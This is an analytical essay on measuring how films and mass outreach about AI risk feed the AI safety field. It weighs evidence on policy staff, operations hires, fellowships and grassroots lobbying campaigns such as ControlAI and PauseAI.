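80,000 Hours has tested paid outreach more thoroughly than most. Bella (2023), in *80,000 Hours has been putting much more resources into growing our audience*, explained that it began spending heavily in 2022 because its website, podcast and advice had a good record of moving people into important work, so it made sense to help more people find them. It aimed most of its ads at students and graduates of leading English-speaking universities. Paid mentions on YouTube channels were its biggest source of growth, and one brought in about 18,000 new subscribers.

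In 2025, 80,000 Hours cut its marketing budget from about $3 million a year to about $1 million, after concluding from an internal analysis that its ads cost too much for the number of promising users they attracted. The analysis gave no reason to doubt the book giveaway for new newsletter subscribers, and 80,000 Hours continued it.

Its director of growth gave further reasons in a comment on *EA orgs overhire comms and underhire growth*. The team had failed to hire another marketer despite hundreds of hours of trying. Career changes take years, so the team was slow to learn which campaigns worked. There was also some evidence that digital marketing was less likely than other channels to find the people who would benefit most from the advice.

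In the post itself, a professional marketer complains that effective altruist organizations neglect this sort of marketing, and adds in the comments that they give up on it too early, since companies often fail several times before they find an approach that works. That may well be true of charities with tiny budgets, but it is a weaker criticism of 80,000 Hours, which had spent millions on the approach and which the marketer agreed was doing relatively well.

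80,000 Hours decided to start a video programme in mid-2024, about a year before the analysis of the ads, so the ads' disappointing results did not lead it to try films. Some of its earlier videos had done well, and audiences were moving from text to video. After the analysis, it shifted its marketing effort towards unpaid content, starting with video. The films had very high viewing figures, but nobody had put them through the test that the ads had failed.

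A film gives viewers half an hour of argument, whereas an ad only directs them to something else, so the films may do better per person reached. But YouTube shows them to a very broad public, and their viewers could easily be less promising than the graduates 80,000 Hours paid to reach. The result for the ads is a reason to expect less from films as a way of recruiting, but it has little bearing on whether films win public support.

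### Estimating what would have happened anyway

The simplest way to estimate a programme's counterfactual effect on someone's career is to ask them. Open Philanthropy asked its respondents whether another event would have had a similar effect if the one they named had never happened. The answers are guesses, and people may give too much credit to a programme they liked.

Sometimes a programme only gets people into the field sooner. Catherine Brewer, who works on AI governance at Coefficient Giving, told her colleague that meeting people in Oxford who were already thinking about AI safety may have made her take it seriously about six months sooner. If someone would have entered the field six months later anyway, the programme has added six months of work rather than a thirty-year career. Those six months could still be valuable if the next few years matter more than later ones.

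An experiment would give better evidence. A film-maker could pay to promote a film in a randomly chosen half of a country's regions and count applications to an introductory course from every region. Suppose the promoted regions produce 300 applications and the others 200. The promotion then caused about 100 applications, and about two careers if one applicant in fifty eventually takes a job in the field. The one-in-fifty rate is the weak point, because it comes from people who found the course in other ways, and the 80,000 Hours analysis suggests that people who arrive through paid promotion may be less likely to go on. For a fellowship, an evaluator could compare applicants who were narrowly accepted with those narrowly rejected, and count how many in each group work in the field two years later.

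Mass media could do well on such tests. Fellowship applicants already know about AI safety and want to work on it, so many of them would find another way in. Several respondents to the 2020 survey had discovered 80,000 Hours by searching the web for careers that do good, and people who are searching will often find something. YouTube, by contrast, recommends films to people who weren't looking for anything like that. Suppose a fellowship places 40 people, 80% of whom would have found similar work without it, while a film leads to nine careers, a third of which would have happened anyway. The fellowship would then have added eight careers and the film six.

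I would not assume that real numbers look like these, and the advantage has probably shrunk.

In 2015 a curious student might have heard about AI risk from one of Bostrom's books or not at all. Since 2023 the subject has been in the news constantly, so someone who misses one film is likely to come across the idea elsewhere. The few viewers who change career may also be the ones who would have sought out the subject anyway. Some fellowships make a large difference even to people who were already keen, as MATS did for Hobbhahn.

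The value of a hire also depends on who else could have filled the job. If a viewer beats fifty other good applicants, the employer gains only the difference between the viewer and the runner-up, but it gains everything the viewer does there if the post would otherwise have stayed empty. 80,000 Hours is cautious about claiming credit for its headhunting service, which gives employers lists of candidates. After 491 searches since 2023, it claimed only 24 placements in which its search had made some difference. A film-maker who wants credit for a new policy adviser or operations manager should first find out how hard the job was to fill.

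## Count the policy staff

How hard a policy job is to fill depends on its requirements, and a film can't help people meet most of them. Some are legal, such as holding the right passport, and others take years to meet.

### The jobs and their requirements

A legislative aide advises an elected politician or a committee, usually on many subjects at once. TechCongress' *Application & Fellowship Resources* describes how its fellows, technologists who spend about a year in the US Congress, do this work. They read bills, meet interest groups and advise other staff, and some help organize hearings or write letters questioning an agency. An agency official writes or enforces the detailed rules that a law calls for. A think-tank analyst works out what the rules should be and publishes the case for them, while a lobbyist or other advocate tries to persuade officials to adopt them.

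Beginners may not work on AI at all. *The US AI policy landscape* warns that an intern in Congress will probably spend much of the time answering phones. It also argues that this can be a better start than a job focused on AI, because policy careers depend so much on contacts and knowing how the institutions work. An evaluator who looks for AI in people's job titles a year or two after a film comes out would miss anyone who took this advice.

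Nationality and location rule out many applicants. The US federal government generally hires only citizens and nationals, with some exceptions, according to *Do I have to be a US citizen to apply* from OPM, its personnel office. 80,000 Hours' *AI policy in the US government* adds that people in federal jobs must live in Washington or spend a lot of time there. Permanent residents can get some jobs in Congress, and many think tanks hire foreigners. Many of the jobs are also partisan, and 80,000 Hours lists donations among the past party ties that applicants need to consider. A campaign that persuades students to donate to a candidate could therefore limit where they can work later. Security clearance seems to be a smaller obstacle, at least at the start. TechCongress doesn't require it, but warns that committees that do may be reluctant to host its fellows.

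It is less clear how much experience people need. In late 2025 MATS Research, which runs the MATS fellowship, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. They thought candidates for governance jobs mainly lacked the combination of policy knowledge and direct experience of government. Many candidates with strong technical skills didn't know which agencies exist or how Congress differs from the executive branch. People can't learn much of this by reading, so MATS recommends placing trainees in a congressional office, agency or think tank, which it considers far more valuable than an isolated policy project.

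TechCongress has had a different experience. Khan reports in *11 Years of TechCongress Recruitment & Selections* that many fellows arrive without government experience, and that this gives many of them an advantage. But these fellows have technical knowledge that a congressional office lacks. Most of the 14 people in TechCongress' *Announcing Our 2025 Fellows* were engineers, data scientists or similar specialists, and at least five had already worked for or with a government body or a think tank. An office may well take someone with no government experience who can explain how a language model works, but a person with neither government experience nor technical knowledge has much less to offer.

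The 38 leaders of AI safety organizations who answered 80,000 Hours' *Survey results* (2025) thought one to three years of policy experience was plenty. Several added that, except for technical research jobs, people with that much experience in a relevant skill might need only an introductory course or a fellowship to learn enough about AI.

Some fellowships require even less. Horizon offers one- to two-year placements in American government offices and think tanks and requires no policy experience (Horizon, 2026). The table compares its conditions with those of TechCongress and of Talos, a European fellowship.

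| | Horizon Fellowship | TechCongress | Talos Fellowship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main location | Washington | Washington | Brussels |
| Legal status | Right to work in the US | US citizens, and some immigrants who arrived as children | EU citizens strongly preferred |
| Experience | None in policy | Two years of work or a recent graduate degree | Early career to senior |
| Time in post | 1–2 years | Under a year to about 13 months, including training | Usually 6 months, for selected fellows |

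### How many people, and how many jobs

Nobody has good figures on the supply of policy staff or the demand for them. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026) reviewed about three years of publications on hiring in the field and found "close to zero" public information on what governance organizations need. The most comprehensive public post it found on the subject dates from 2023.

The author counted roughly 15 to 20 fellowships within the AI safety community that prepare people for governance and policy jobs. Somewhere in the mid-hundreds of people finish them each year, though that number is a guess. Research fellowships should graduate 2,000 to 2,500 people in 2026.

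*What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI*, by the same author, covers three years of advertisements from the 80,000 Hours job board. Of these, 890 called for policy skills and 1,571 for research skills, or about 300 and 520 a year. If "mid-hundreds" means 500, there are fewer than two new policy fellows for each policy posting, compared with four or five research fellows for each research posting.

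That makes policy look much less crowded, but the comparison is crude. It counts some 414 postings on both sides because they listed both skills. It also misses jobs that employers fill without advertising, which the author suspects is especially common for senior posts. The count of fellows probably also leaves out general technology programmes such as TechCongress, whose alumni compete for the same jobs.

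Government employers wanted policy skills most, asking for them in 212 of 386 postings (55%). More than half of the 386 came from the UK AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models and hires many engineers. Without the institute, the share rises to 75%. About a third of postings for leadership jobs (118 of 349) asked for policy skills, while fewer than one in ten asked for research skills.

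Another head-count suggests a shortage of advocates in particular. The head of an American advocacy group, who wanted funders to move money from research to advocacy, counted the equivalent of 202.5 full-time researchers on US AI governance but only 55.75 advocates. The count relied on organizations' websites and LinkedIn profiles, excluded government employees and most professors, and involved many quick judgements about how to classify people.

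Even if the ratio is right, it shows how funders have spent their money rather than how many advocates they would like to hire but can't find. The head-count left out the group's own ten staff because most of the big donors had turned the group down and its staff would probably soon need jobs in other fields. Those ten people were already willing to do advocacy but lacked a salary, so a film that inspired ten more like them would not have helped.

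There is better evidence that employers struggle to find particular kinds of people. The leaders in the 80,000 Hours survey listed people with policy experience, and European citizens who know about AI, among the hardest to find. BlueDot's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* describes a search for people with a strong record who can lead work independently. After talking to many governance experts, Hazell (2023) listed twelve kinds of people that Open Philanthropy hoped to fund, in *AI Governance Talent Profiles We'd Like to See*. Eleven were established professionals, such as chip engineers, practising lawyers and people with years of policy work in Washington. Only the twelfth, a good writer suited to journalism, could easily have been a newcomer.

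All of this rests on small numbers. MATS Research held fewer interviews about governance than about technical work, and it calls its findings a synthesis of impressions. When a reader asked how well the predictions in its 2024 report had held up, MATS replied that it hadn't specifically checked. Employers also lose nothing by asking for better applicants than they have, so their requests don't prove that a job will stay empty.

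### What the fellowships produce

According to Talos Network's *Support Talos AI policy placements*, 58 of the network's 83 alumni from 2022 to 2025 (70%) moved into jobs that contribute directly to AI policy and safety. Some work at the European Commission, the British institute or think tanks. Talos now trains about 50 people a year, through eight weeks of reading and discussion plus a week in Brussels, and finds paid placements for the best of them.

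Talos wrote this appeal to raise money, and it overstates one piece of evidence. It claims that the 80,000 Hours survey ranked Talos as the second-best source of AI policy talent in the world. The survey asked which steps were best for people who wanted to improve their skills, and Talos came second in mentions, after BlueDot's courses. That is a good result, but the survey didn't rank sources of policy talent. A placement rate also doesn't show whether Talos fellows do more to reduce the risk than the people employers would otherwise have hired, a question raised in the only comment on the appeal.

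By mid-2025 TechCongress had placed 123 fellows in Congress, and 30 of them had stayed as full-time congressional staff. About a third of its fellows remain in government, a third go to think tanks and other non-profits, and a third return to industry in jobs closer to policy.

It isn't obvious how many of these people an evaluator should count as AI safety policy staff. TechCongress' *Where They're Serving* describes what each of the 15 fellows for 2026 is working on. Nine of the descriptions mention AI, alongside subjects such as energy, jobs, surveillance and national security. An evaluator could reasonably count all nine fellows, since aides who understand AI will be useful if Congress takes up a safety bill, or none, since no description mentions catastrophic risk. Either way, the evaluator should apply the same rule to a film and a fellowship. If a fellow who works on data centres counts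 for TechCongress, a viewer who takes a similar job should count for the film.

### Newcomers who enter policy after a film or book

The career surveys combined policy staff with researchers, so they don't show how many people entered policy after a film or book. The fellowships could easily find out. TechCongress' *Measuring Diversity* gives the shares of women, people of colour, LGBTQ+ people and veterans at each stage of selection in 2022, but not how applicants had heard of the programme. TechCongress asks its fellows whether anybody nominated them, since it pays $500 for a successful nomination from an underrepresented group. It could ask on the same form what first drew them to AI policy. If it also asked rejected applicants, it could compare the two groups and learn whether films attract people it wants.

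The answers should be anonymous. Some policy organizations in Washington that worry about AI catastrophe prefer to present themselves as mainstream think tanks, and their staff may not want to publicly credit a film about human extinction.

### People already in government who change their priorities

Broad outreach can also affect policy without anyone changing jobs. An official may hear a podcast and start paying attention to AI risk without being briefed by campaigners. This person already has the right citizenship, the contacts and the knowledge of how to move a proposal through a department. Reaching an official can also affect policy much sooner than persuading a student to change careers.

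De Santis's *80,000 Hours is hiring for 6 roles* gives some evidence that such people are in the audience. The makers of the 80,000 Hours podcast, whose interviews reach tens of thousands of people, regularly hear from listeners in government who find the episodes useful in their work. This comes from the podcast's own job advertisement, and an official can find an interview useful without doing anything differently. To count these listeners, the makers would need to ask each one what they did afterwards, such as writing a memo, proposing a question for a hearing or changing a draft rule, and whether they would have done it anyway.

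Horizon's Career Accelerator, a part-time online programme, invites applications from experienced people who have "recently become interested in AI" and want to move towards technology policy. This suggests that some policy professionals change direction, since Horizon presumably expects enough of them to apply. Their interest may have come from the news or ChatGPT, though, rather than from a film.

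A count of new hires would miss nearly all of this. Suppose a legislative aide who covers ten subjects reads a book and goes from spending 5% of the week on AI safety to 25%. Five such aides would add as much work on the subject as one full-time recruit, without anyone changing employer. (The figures are invented.) The aides might be more useful than the recruit if legislators already trust them, or less useful if they switch to another topic once AI safety is out of the news.

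### Does a bigger audience fill these jobs?

A large audience will contain some people who could do policy work. Whether reaching them helps depends on what limits how many people get these jobs.

Imagine a fellowship with 20 places and 2,000 applicants, 60 of whom would do well. A film brings in 500 more applicants of the same average quality, 15 of whom would also do well. The fellowship still takes 20 people, about four of whom now come from the film. Those four replace others who were probably almost as good.

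If only 15 of the original 2,000 applicants meet the requirements, five places stay empty. About four of the film's 500 applicants would then qualify, and all four would be additional policy staff. But a film for the general public may well attract weaker applicants. If only one in a thousand qualifies, the film fills half a place on average, and the staff have 500 more applications to read.

Competition for places suggests that many programmes are in the first position. Mason-Williams was one of 20 Talos fellows chosen from "thousands of applicants" (*My Experience as a Talos Fellow*, 2025), which implies an acceptance rate of 1% or less. Pivotal, whose fellowship leads to research and policy careers, usually accepts about 3%. Selection at these rates is partly luck, and *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* argues that programmes are probably already losing many promising people. More applications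 would leave reviewers less time for each one.

Yet at least a few governance fellowships accepted fewer people than they had room for, even though most had plenty of applicants. The review suggests that these fellowships may struggle to find people who meet the basic requirements. The shortage may be greatest among experienced people. In 2026 Talos started a separate programme for people with ten or more years of experience, because the institutions that host its fellows described a lack of senior staff as a major bottleneck. Talos says it doesn't yet know whether these people will achieve more than junior ones.

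Funding also limits the number of places. Talos needs €20,000 for each six-month junior placement, and it says that some European institutions can't accept staff whose pay comes entirely from a single American donor. A larger audience doesn't ease these limits unless some of its members donate.

Outreach has the best chance of adding policy staff where interest in AI is the only thing missing. The EU has about 450 million people, so European citizens with AI knowledge are scarce because few of them have the knowledge. A civil servant in Warsaw who sees a good film about AI risk in Polish and then takes a short course could become one of the people employers say they can't find. A 20-year-old who sees the same film still needs a degree, some experience and probably a fellowship place, which thousands of others already want.

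Nobody can tell which of these two viewers is more typical without better data on who watches films about AI risk. Students probably outnumber civil servants in most YouTube audiences, and for them the critics seem to be mostly right that more reach means more rejections. But the critics' evidence comes from people who applied to programmes, and recruiters don't see everyone. 80,000 Hours' headhunters had a database of more than 16,000 candidates, yet about half of the people who got the jobs they were trying to fill had never been in it. That figure covers all kinds of jobs, and many of those people may have been well known to the employer. Still, it shows that the field's lists of candidates are far from complete, and an experienced official who has just become interested in AI is unlikely to be on them.

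## Count the operations and management staff

Operations jobs have few of the formal requirements that limit who can work in policy. Organizing a conference or recruiting staff takes no party ties or government experience, and many people do similar work in other industries. A film or book might therefore seem more likely to fill these jobs than policy jobs, but AI safety organizations report hundreds of applications for a single post as well as a shortage of operations staff.

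### The evidence of a shortage

*AI safety's biggest talent gap isn't researchers* (2026), published in April by Kairos and Constellation, argues in detail that the field is short of "generalists", a label that covers programme managers, recruiters, chiefs of staff and founders. Kairos supports university groups and runs SPAR, a research training programme, and Constellation runs a workspace in Berkeley for people in AI safety. They compare the 2,000 to 2,500 people in that year's 20 or so research fellowships with some 300 in about seven programmes for other kinds of work.

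They also found that advertisements for research posts often attracted dozens of qualified applicants. Advertisements for other posts often attracted hundreds of applicants, but only 0 to 5 who were committed to the mission, knew enough about AI safety and were generally competent.

Kairos and Constellation had a reason to stress the shortage, because they used the same post to launch the Generator Residency, a programme to fill it. They had also talked to about 30 senior leaders in six months, so they were well placed to notice any shortage. But the figure of 0 to 5 rests partly on anecdotes from unnamed employers. The jobs they had in mind mostly required more knowledge of AI safety than an introductory course provides, and any employer who requires this will reject most applicants from outside the field.

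The count of fellowships is weaker evidence than it looks. Kairos and Constellation estimate that a few thousand people do AI safety research and a few hundred do other work in the field, a ratio of very roughly ten to one. The fellowships train about eight researchers for every person they train for other work, so on these numbers they train people in about the same proportions as the field employs them.

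However, hardly any of the 300 are learning to run an organization. The seven programmes train journalists, founders, communicators, student organizers and policy staff. For field-building generalists, the main options are Kairos's Pathfinder programme for student organizers and a few places on Constellation's Astra fellowship. Kairos and Constellation think these lead to only 5 to 10 hires a year.

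Employers advertise far more jobs than that. Over three years, 1,061 postings on the 80,000 Hours job board listed operations or management skills, or about 350 a year, compared with about 520 a year for research. The operations figure is somewhat high because the board filed strategy jobs under operations until mid-2024, and it includes jobs that an experienced administrator from any industry could do. Even so, employers must be finding most of their operations staff outside the fellowships.

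Other employers describe similar gaps. The leaders surveyed by 80,000 Hours said chiefs of staff were among the hardest people to hire. In 80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* (2026), Ryan Kidd, who helps run MATS, listed research managers, executives who have led teams of 30 or more, and people willing to do support work. He said research managers are scarce partly because people who care about AI safety generally want to do the research themselves. A film could help fill these gaps at almost no extra cost by showing somebody running an organization as well as somebody writing code.

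### Hundreds of applicants, few of them suitable

As with policy jobs, more applicants may only mean more applications for employers to read. Kairos and Constellation expected readers to ask why none of the hundreds of existing applicants are suitable, and answered by dividing operations work into two kinds.

"Hard ops" means finance, law, personnel and similar specialist work. Organizations can usually hire experienced professionals for these jobs even if they know nothing about AI safety. "Soft ops" means running programmes, managing talent and general problem-solving. Kairos and Constellation say people in these jobs need to care about the mission and know the field well enough to spot opportunities an outsider would miss. For example, the organizer of a workshop on AI security has to decide which forty people would gain most from meeting each other.

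Outreach matters little for hard ops, because an accountant doesn't need to know about AI risk to keep a charity's books. If someone who saw a film about extinction becomes the charity's accountant, the film has added little, because the charity could have hired another accountant. A film might add someone useful in soft ops, but half an hour of viewing won't teach them the field.

Suppose, to use invented figures, that a soft-ops post attracts 400 applicants. Three are suitable, and another 40 are capable and committed but know too little about AI safety. A film that brings in 400 more applicants of the same kind adds three suitable candidates. A course that brings half of the 40 up to standard adds 20. If knowledge is what most applicants lack, training the people who have already applied makes more sense than looking for new ones.

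Knowledge may not be what they lack. In 2026 two professionals who were themselves trying to move into AI safety interviewed employers and job-seekers about operations and management jobs. One organization reported 670 applications for a single special-projects post. One hiring manager routinely found at least 20 people per round who looked ready for the next stage, which is hard to reconcile with 0 to 5. But another organization found that candidates with impressive operations CVs did surprisingly badly in work trials, while someone with a less obvious background did very well. Both reports could be true if many people look suitable on paper but few can do the work.

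Employers also have little time to tell applicants apart. The interviewers heard that some spend as little as 30 seconds on a CV, while five minutes is typical elsewhere. At five minutes each, 670 applications take 56 hours to read. At 30 seconds they take under six, but someone reading that fast will probably favour the names of familiar fellowships over a career at a hospital or a ministry. Some recruiters also complained that some applicants had tailored their CVs so closely to the job, apparently with AI, that they couldn't discuss their own experience when called. More publicity would make this problem worse unless employers improve how they select people.

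### Can a newcomer learn the field in weeks?

The case for broad outreach is stronger if AI safety organizations are short of experienced people. In their first round, the two interviewers collected eight responses from staff who hire for or run these organizations. Several said motivated juniors were plentiful, but people with judgement built over years in management, communications or dealing with institutions were scarce. They thought a competent senior professional could learn enough about AI safety for most such jobs in weeks, whereas a junior would need years to gain the experience.

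If they are right, a popular film could be a sensible way to find operations staff. Its audience will include people who have spent fifteen years running hospitals, charities or factories and who never look at an AI safety job board. One organization told the interviewers that it had hired a senior person with no background in the field to deal with outside institutions, and that this person picked up the context in weeks and greatly improved its work. Apollo Research's people and operations manager, Joping Chai, also came from outside the field. According to *AI Safety Needs Generalists* (2026), a panel announcement, Chai had worked for a consultancy, an online retailer and Singapore's civil service.

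These are success stories, and employers have less reason to mention the outsiders who struggled. The interviewees disagreed about research managers. One thought a good project manager without research experience would have difficulty, and another thought seniority mattered more. Most of the eight responses came from field-building and governance organizations, so they may not apply to technical ones. The leader of one small research organization said that hiring operations staff was no longer a serious problem, because a personal referral had filled the last gap.

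A commenter who used to run AI Safety ANZ, a small group in Australia and New Zealand, doubted that newcomers could learn enough in weeks without a lot of individual mentoring. People in AI safety hold very different views of the problem, and a newcomer can memorize a summary of each without understanding any of them. The commenter also worried about promotion. An accountant who knows little about AI risk may do excellent work, but a few years later might be setting strategy, there or at another organization.

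### Clay's argument about research fellowships

Chris Clay argued in 2025 that the AI safety field already turns away many of the people it needs. He had completed a selective pre-university fellowship, then spent six months applying to other programmes without success. After about 30 hours of research and conversations with people across the field, he concluded that most ways into it select for research ability, even among people who will end up doing other work.

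Most research fellowships reject more than 95% of applicants. Clay gives the example of a person who is better at research than 94% of people, and so just misses a place, but better than 99% at advocacy or government work. That person may leave the field, or never learn that it has jobs other than research. People who get places are much more likely to stay, and some later run organizations, although management may be only their second-best skill.

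Clay thought employers then favour these people because a research fellowship looks like proof of commitment. He imagined two candidates for a senior management job. One had done MATS, become a researcher and risen to research manager. The other had an MBA, had managed people at a technology company and had discovered AI safety in mid-career. Clay expected many employers to see the MATS graduate as more committed, even if the other candidate had spent evenings running a local AI safety group.

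A hiring manager replied that the MATS graduate was the better choice for a different reason: management is easier to teach than the technology. A mathematician who had worked in the civil service agreed, and described teaching mathematics to non-technical people at an effective altruist organization, all of whom dropped out.

I find this reply convincing for some jobs but irrelevant to others. Someone who decides which experiments to fund needs to understand them, but someone who finds the office, runs hiring rounds and notices conflicts between colleagues probably doesn't. 80,000 Hours reports that even in research management, project managers and executive coaches can do excellent work with some familiarity with the research.

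The hiring manager also conceded part of Clay's case, agreeing that employers know what success at MATS looks like but often don't know what it looks like elsewhere. The manager had hired four people who looked less committed to effective altruism than either of Clay's candidates, and guessed that two or three of them would have been rejected if the person reading their CVs hadn't recognized what made them stand out. An experienced professional who applies after seeing a film runs the same risk.

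### What happens to people who try

In at least one clear case, a film brought someone like this towards the field. Marais (2026), in *Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026*, describes working as a freelance web designer and worrying about AI's effect on the trade. In late 2025 YouTube recommended the AI in Context film about AI 2027. Marais read more, took an introductory course on effective altruism and decided to work on AI safety.

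Six months later, Marais had redesigned one organization's website and part of another's without pay, taken career advice from two services and attended a conference. People kept saying that the field needed these skills, but nobody had yet offered Marais a paid contract. An evaluator in June 2026 would have had to count useful work, not just hires, to give the film credit for Marais's work on the two websites.

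In a reply to Marais, a commenter who works in communications argued that if demand for generalists were really so high, nobody would have to work unpaid for months to get a job. On that view, the field is short only of "highly skilled generalists". Ben West, who hires for such roles, asked how to put that in a job advertisement. He said that a title with "senior" in it puts off talented young people, and that asking for the highly skilled selects for self-confidence. Referrals from trusted people work better, he said, but they don't bring in anyone outside his circle.

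In a second round, the two professionals interviewed others trying to enter the field. Thirteen people, with an average of 15 years' experience, called the move the most complicated career change they had made. One went through eight stages in eight months for a job managing a small team. Seven of those interviewed could no longer justify the effort, and five were starting their own projects. The interviewers found many of these people through their first article about the problem, so people with complaints were probably more likely to come forward.

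A slow process might be worth it if it selects for commitment, but it also favors people with savings. At least three of the people interviewed had left stable, well-paid jobs while supporting families. Others with the same skills can't afford to do that, however strongly a film affects them.

In May 2026, Jen B. posted *A plea to the laid off from an ex-Googler* on LinkedIn, a small test of reaching experienced people through social media. She suggested that laid-off technology workers add a few AI safety jobs to the ones they were already applying for. This is good advice for an applicant, but if many people follow it, employers will have even more applications to sort.

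People booked 27 calls with Jen B. within a day, but only about 11 had taken place when Jen B. wrote *Learnings from a 'viral' Linkedin post*. Jen B. had expected callers who already understood the risks and needed guidance on finding a job. But many needed an introduction to the subject, and some who had worked in content moderation thought AI safety meant preventing offensive or illegal output. Jen B. chose five callers to stay in touch with, including two for monthly coaching.

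BlueDot, which had paid to promote the appeal, at first counted five course applications from people who credited it. By July, one mid-career programme manager had won a place on a security residency, and an operations candidate had reached late-stage job interviews. These are respectable results for a cheap experiment, but the coaching took a lot of time, and Jen B. concluded that mass media might serve people with only a passing interest better than individual calls. Films would then introduce the subject, and advisers would spend their time on people who had already decided to act.

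### Inviting people directly

Recruiters may not need to wait for experienced professionals to see a film, because they can find them through their track records. *A proposed strategy to attract competent, experienced talent* (2026) argues that the field can't rely on mid-career people coming across a Robert Miles video and quitting their jobs. It recommends identifying talented people from their past work, inviting them to a short workshop, and then offering grants and introductions to those who want to move.

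The model for this targeted outreach was Praxis, a weekend event in August 2026 for about 40 of the world's best debaters. The organizers chose whom to invite from competition results and helped interested guests apply for programmes afterwards. The same method might work for physicists or mathematicians, who publish their results. It would be harder to use for operations staff, because there is no public ranking of chiefs of staff and much of their best work is invisible outside their own organization. A broad appeal is more useful for finding them because it lets people identify themselves.

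One commenter argued that the move shouldn't be too easy, because a difficult route shows who is really committed. Workshop organizers also can't be sure in advance who shares their concerns, whereas someone who applies because of a film has at least shown some interest.

### The Generator Residency

Kairos and Constellation designed the Generator Residency to give generalists the kind of track record that researchers get from fellowships. Organizations are reluctant to give important operations work to untested juniors because a badly run payroll or hiring round can seriously damage the organization, while a weak research project mostly wastes a mentor's time. Juniors in operations therefore have no way to prove themselves.

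Demand for places was high enough to cause some resentment. *On revolutionary love in AI safety* (2026) describes an online panel in May where speakers explained how badly the field needed generalists. Several audience members who had just been turned down for the residency asked why a field so short of people was so selective. The panel advised them to produce work that employers could judge. That might help one applicant beat another, but it doesn't create more places.

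The first 27 residents spent the summer in Berkeley, with a stipend of $6,000 a month plus housing. *What 27 AI safety generalists are building this summer* (2026) describes their projects. Two residents worked as chiefs of staff. Another interviewed more than ten managers in the field, found that new managers typically get no training, and began piloting workshops for them. Two others organized a three-day event for experienced professionals considering a move into AI safety.

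More than half of the residents worked on recruiting, training or placing other people. This could be very valuable if the shortage is as serious as their hosts believe, but it creates a risk of double counting. A recruiter is useful because of the people they bring in, so an evaluator shouldn't credit the programme with both the recruiter and every recruit.

The residency's job placement results are still unknown. Kairos and Constellation hoped to place most job-seeking residents within 12 months of the programme's end, or by August 2027. Kairos (2026) calls the first cohort successful and is hiring someone to expand the programme, but gives no placement figures.

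The shortage may have changed by then. Kairos has $50 million from Coefficient Giving to spend over two years. It reports that field-building groups have redirected much of their effort towards generalists since April, and that many people have begun to switch from research. Interest in the field is also rising quickly, and no single film explains the rise. Applications to SPAR went from 2,400 to 6,000 in six months, and many applicants said that recent events involving AI had prompted them. The number of strong applicants rose more slowly than the total, and Kairos has had to automate much of its screening. Viewers of a film released now will face more competition for jobs than Marais did, unless organizations create jobs as fast as people apply for them.

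## Count the organizers and the pressure they put on lawmakers

People can write to a lawmaker or start a local group without being hired first, so a large audience should be more useful for organizing and putting pressure on lawmakers than for filling jobs. An evaluator can count the people who take each step between watching a video and organizing others. It is harder to find out whether lawmakers then act differently.

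### From viewer to organizer

ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against superintelligence, publishes many of these counts. ControlAI (2026) reports that between December 2024 and January 2026 it worked with creators on 14 videos, for channels with more than 20 million subscribers in total. In the same period, more than 30,000 people in Britain and the United States used its online tools to send their lawmakers more than 160,000 messages. By June, ControlAI had raised its count of messages to 195,000, though that figure comes from a page about its American work and may leave out Britain.

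These numbers work out to about one letter-writer for every 670 subscribers, but that isn't a conversion rate, because many subscribers never saw the videos, some follow several of the channels, and some letter-writers found the tools another way. The number of messages also makes the campaign look bigger than it is, because each person sent about five, probably in part because an American has two senators and a representative to write to.

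The Siliconversations video led to about one email for every 40 views, which is a better guide to how a film's viewers respond to a direct request to write. If those viewers also sent about five emails each, about one person wrote for every 200 views. That rate is probably near the top of the range, since few films are devoted to that one request.

Team Human's *#TeamHuman*, from creators with more than 300 million subscribers between them, invites people to sign a statement calling for a global slowdown of AI through international agreements. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, will deliver the signatures to lawmakers in Washington and Brussels. Signing takes seconds and requires only a name and an email address, so a lawmaker learns less about how much a voter cares from a signature than from a letter.

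PauseAI, a movement for an international pause in the development of advanced AI, has national groups in more than fifteen countries. It has listed more than 2,000 members on its online chat server and more than 100 volunteers, or about one volunteer for every 20 members.

Turnout at PauseAI's British protests has grown. When the organizer of PauseAI UK began spending most of their working time on the group in 2025, its largest protest had drawn fewer than 50 people. In February 2026, about 300 people marched past the London offices of OpenAI and other technology companies. About half came with Pull the Plug, a group concerned with the harm AI already does, so PauseAI's own turnout had roughly tripled.

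Local organizers get these supporters to put pressure on particular politicians. PauseAI UK's local groups give a standard talk on AI risk, take as many members as possible to meet their MP, and arrange transport to protests. PauseAI UK would like 20 volunteers in every MP's constituency, or 13,000 people in total. PauseAI US, an independent organization, asks its local leaders for five to ten unpaid hours a week and wants them to know something about AI governance. In *PauseCon US*, it invited volunteers to Washington for four days in April 2026 to learn lobbying and meet the staff of their members of Congress.

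The people who train and coordinate volunteers often need a salary. PauseAI UK costs about £100,000 a year, and in mid-2026 it had no secured funding beyond the end of June. Gates (2026), in the roundup *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*, argues that such groups are very underfunded compared with the rest of AI safety. Gates used to run one, and most of the groups in the roundup wrote their own entries, so they had an interest in that conclusion. Still, a film that sends a group a hundred more newcomers may produce few organizers if the group can't pay anyone to welcome them.

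### Public pressure and direct lobbying

In Britain, ControlAI combines letters from the public with private briefings by its staff, and the briefings seem to have produced most of its results. The fullest account is a 2026 assessment by the forum user lgonza and a co-author. By 5 May 2026, 125 lawmakers had signed ControlAI's statement on AI: 93 at Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 in the devolved legislatures. ControlAI had started in December 2024 with no contacts in Parliament. Since then, about three full-time staff had held more than 160 meetings, and about 48.5% of the lawmakers who weren't already supporters signed after a meeting.

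ControlAI also had a mailing list of more than 200,000 people, about a quarter of them in Britain. The British subscribers had sent over 10,000 emails, which, according to the assessment, produced about 5 to 10 signatures, or 4–8% of the total. That is one signature for every 1,000 to 2,000 emails. In August, the campaign's home page, ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI*, attributed its support among lawmakers partly to "thousands of messages from people like you". Based on the assessment's figures, a film-maker who sent viewers to the email tool could claim only a small share of the credit.

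But the estimate of 5 to 10 may be too low. If 48.5% of 160 meetings each led one lawmaker to sign, the meetings produced about 78 signatures. About 47 lawmakers must then have signed without a meeting or before their meeting started, and a few of them may have heard from constituents first. Letters could also make a lawmaker more willing to accept a meeting, and the signature would then seem to result from the briefing alone. ControlAI could check this by recording how many constituents had written to each lawmaker before its staff asked for a meeting.

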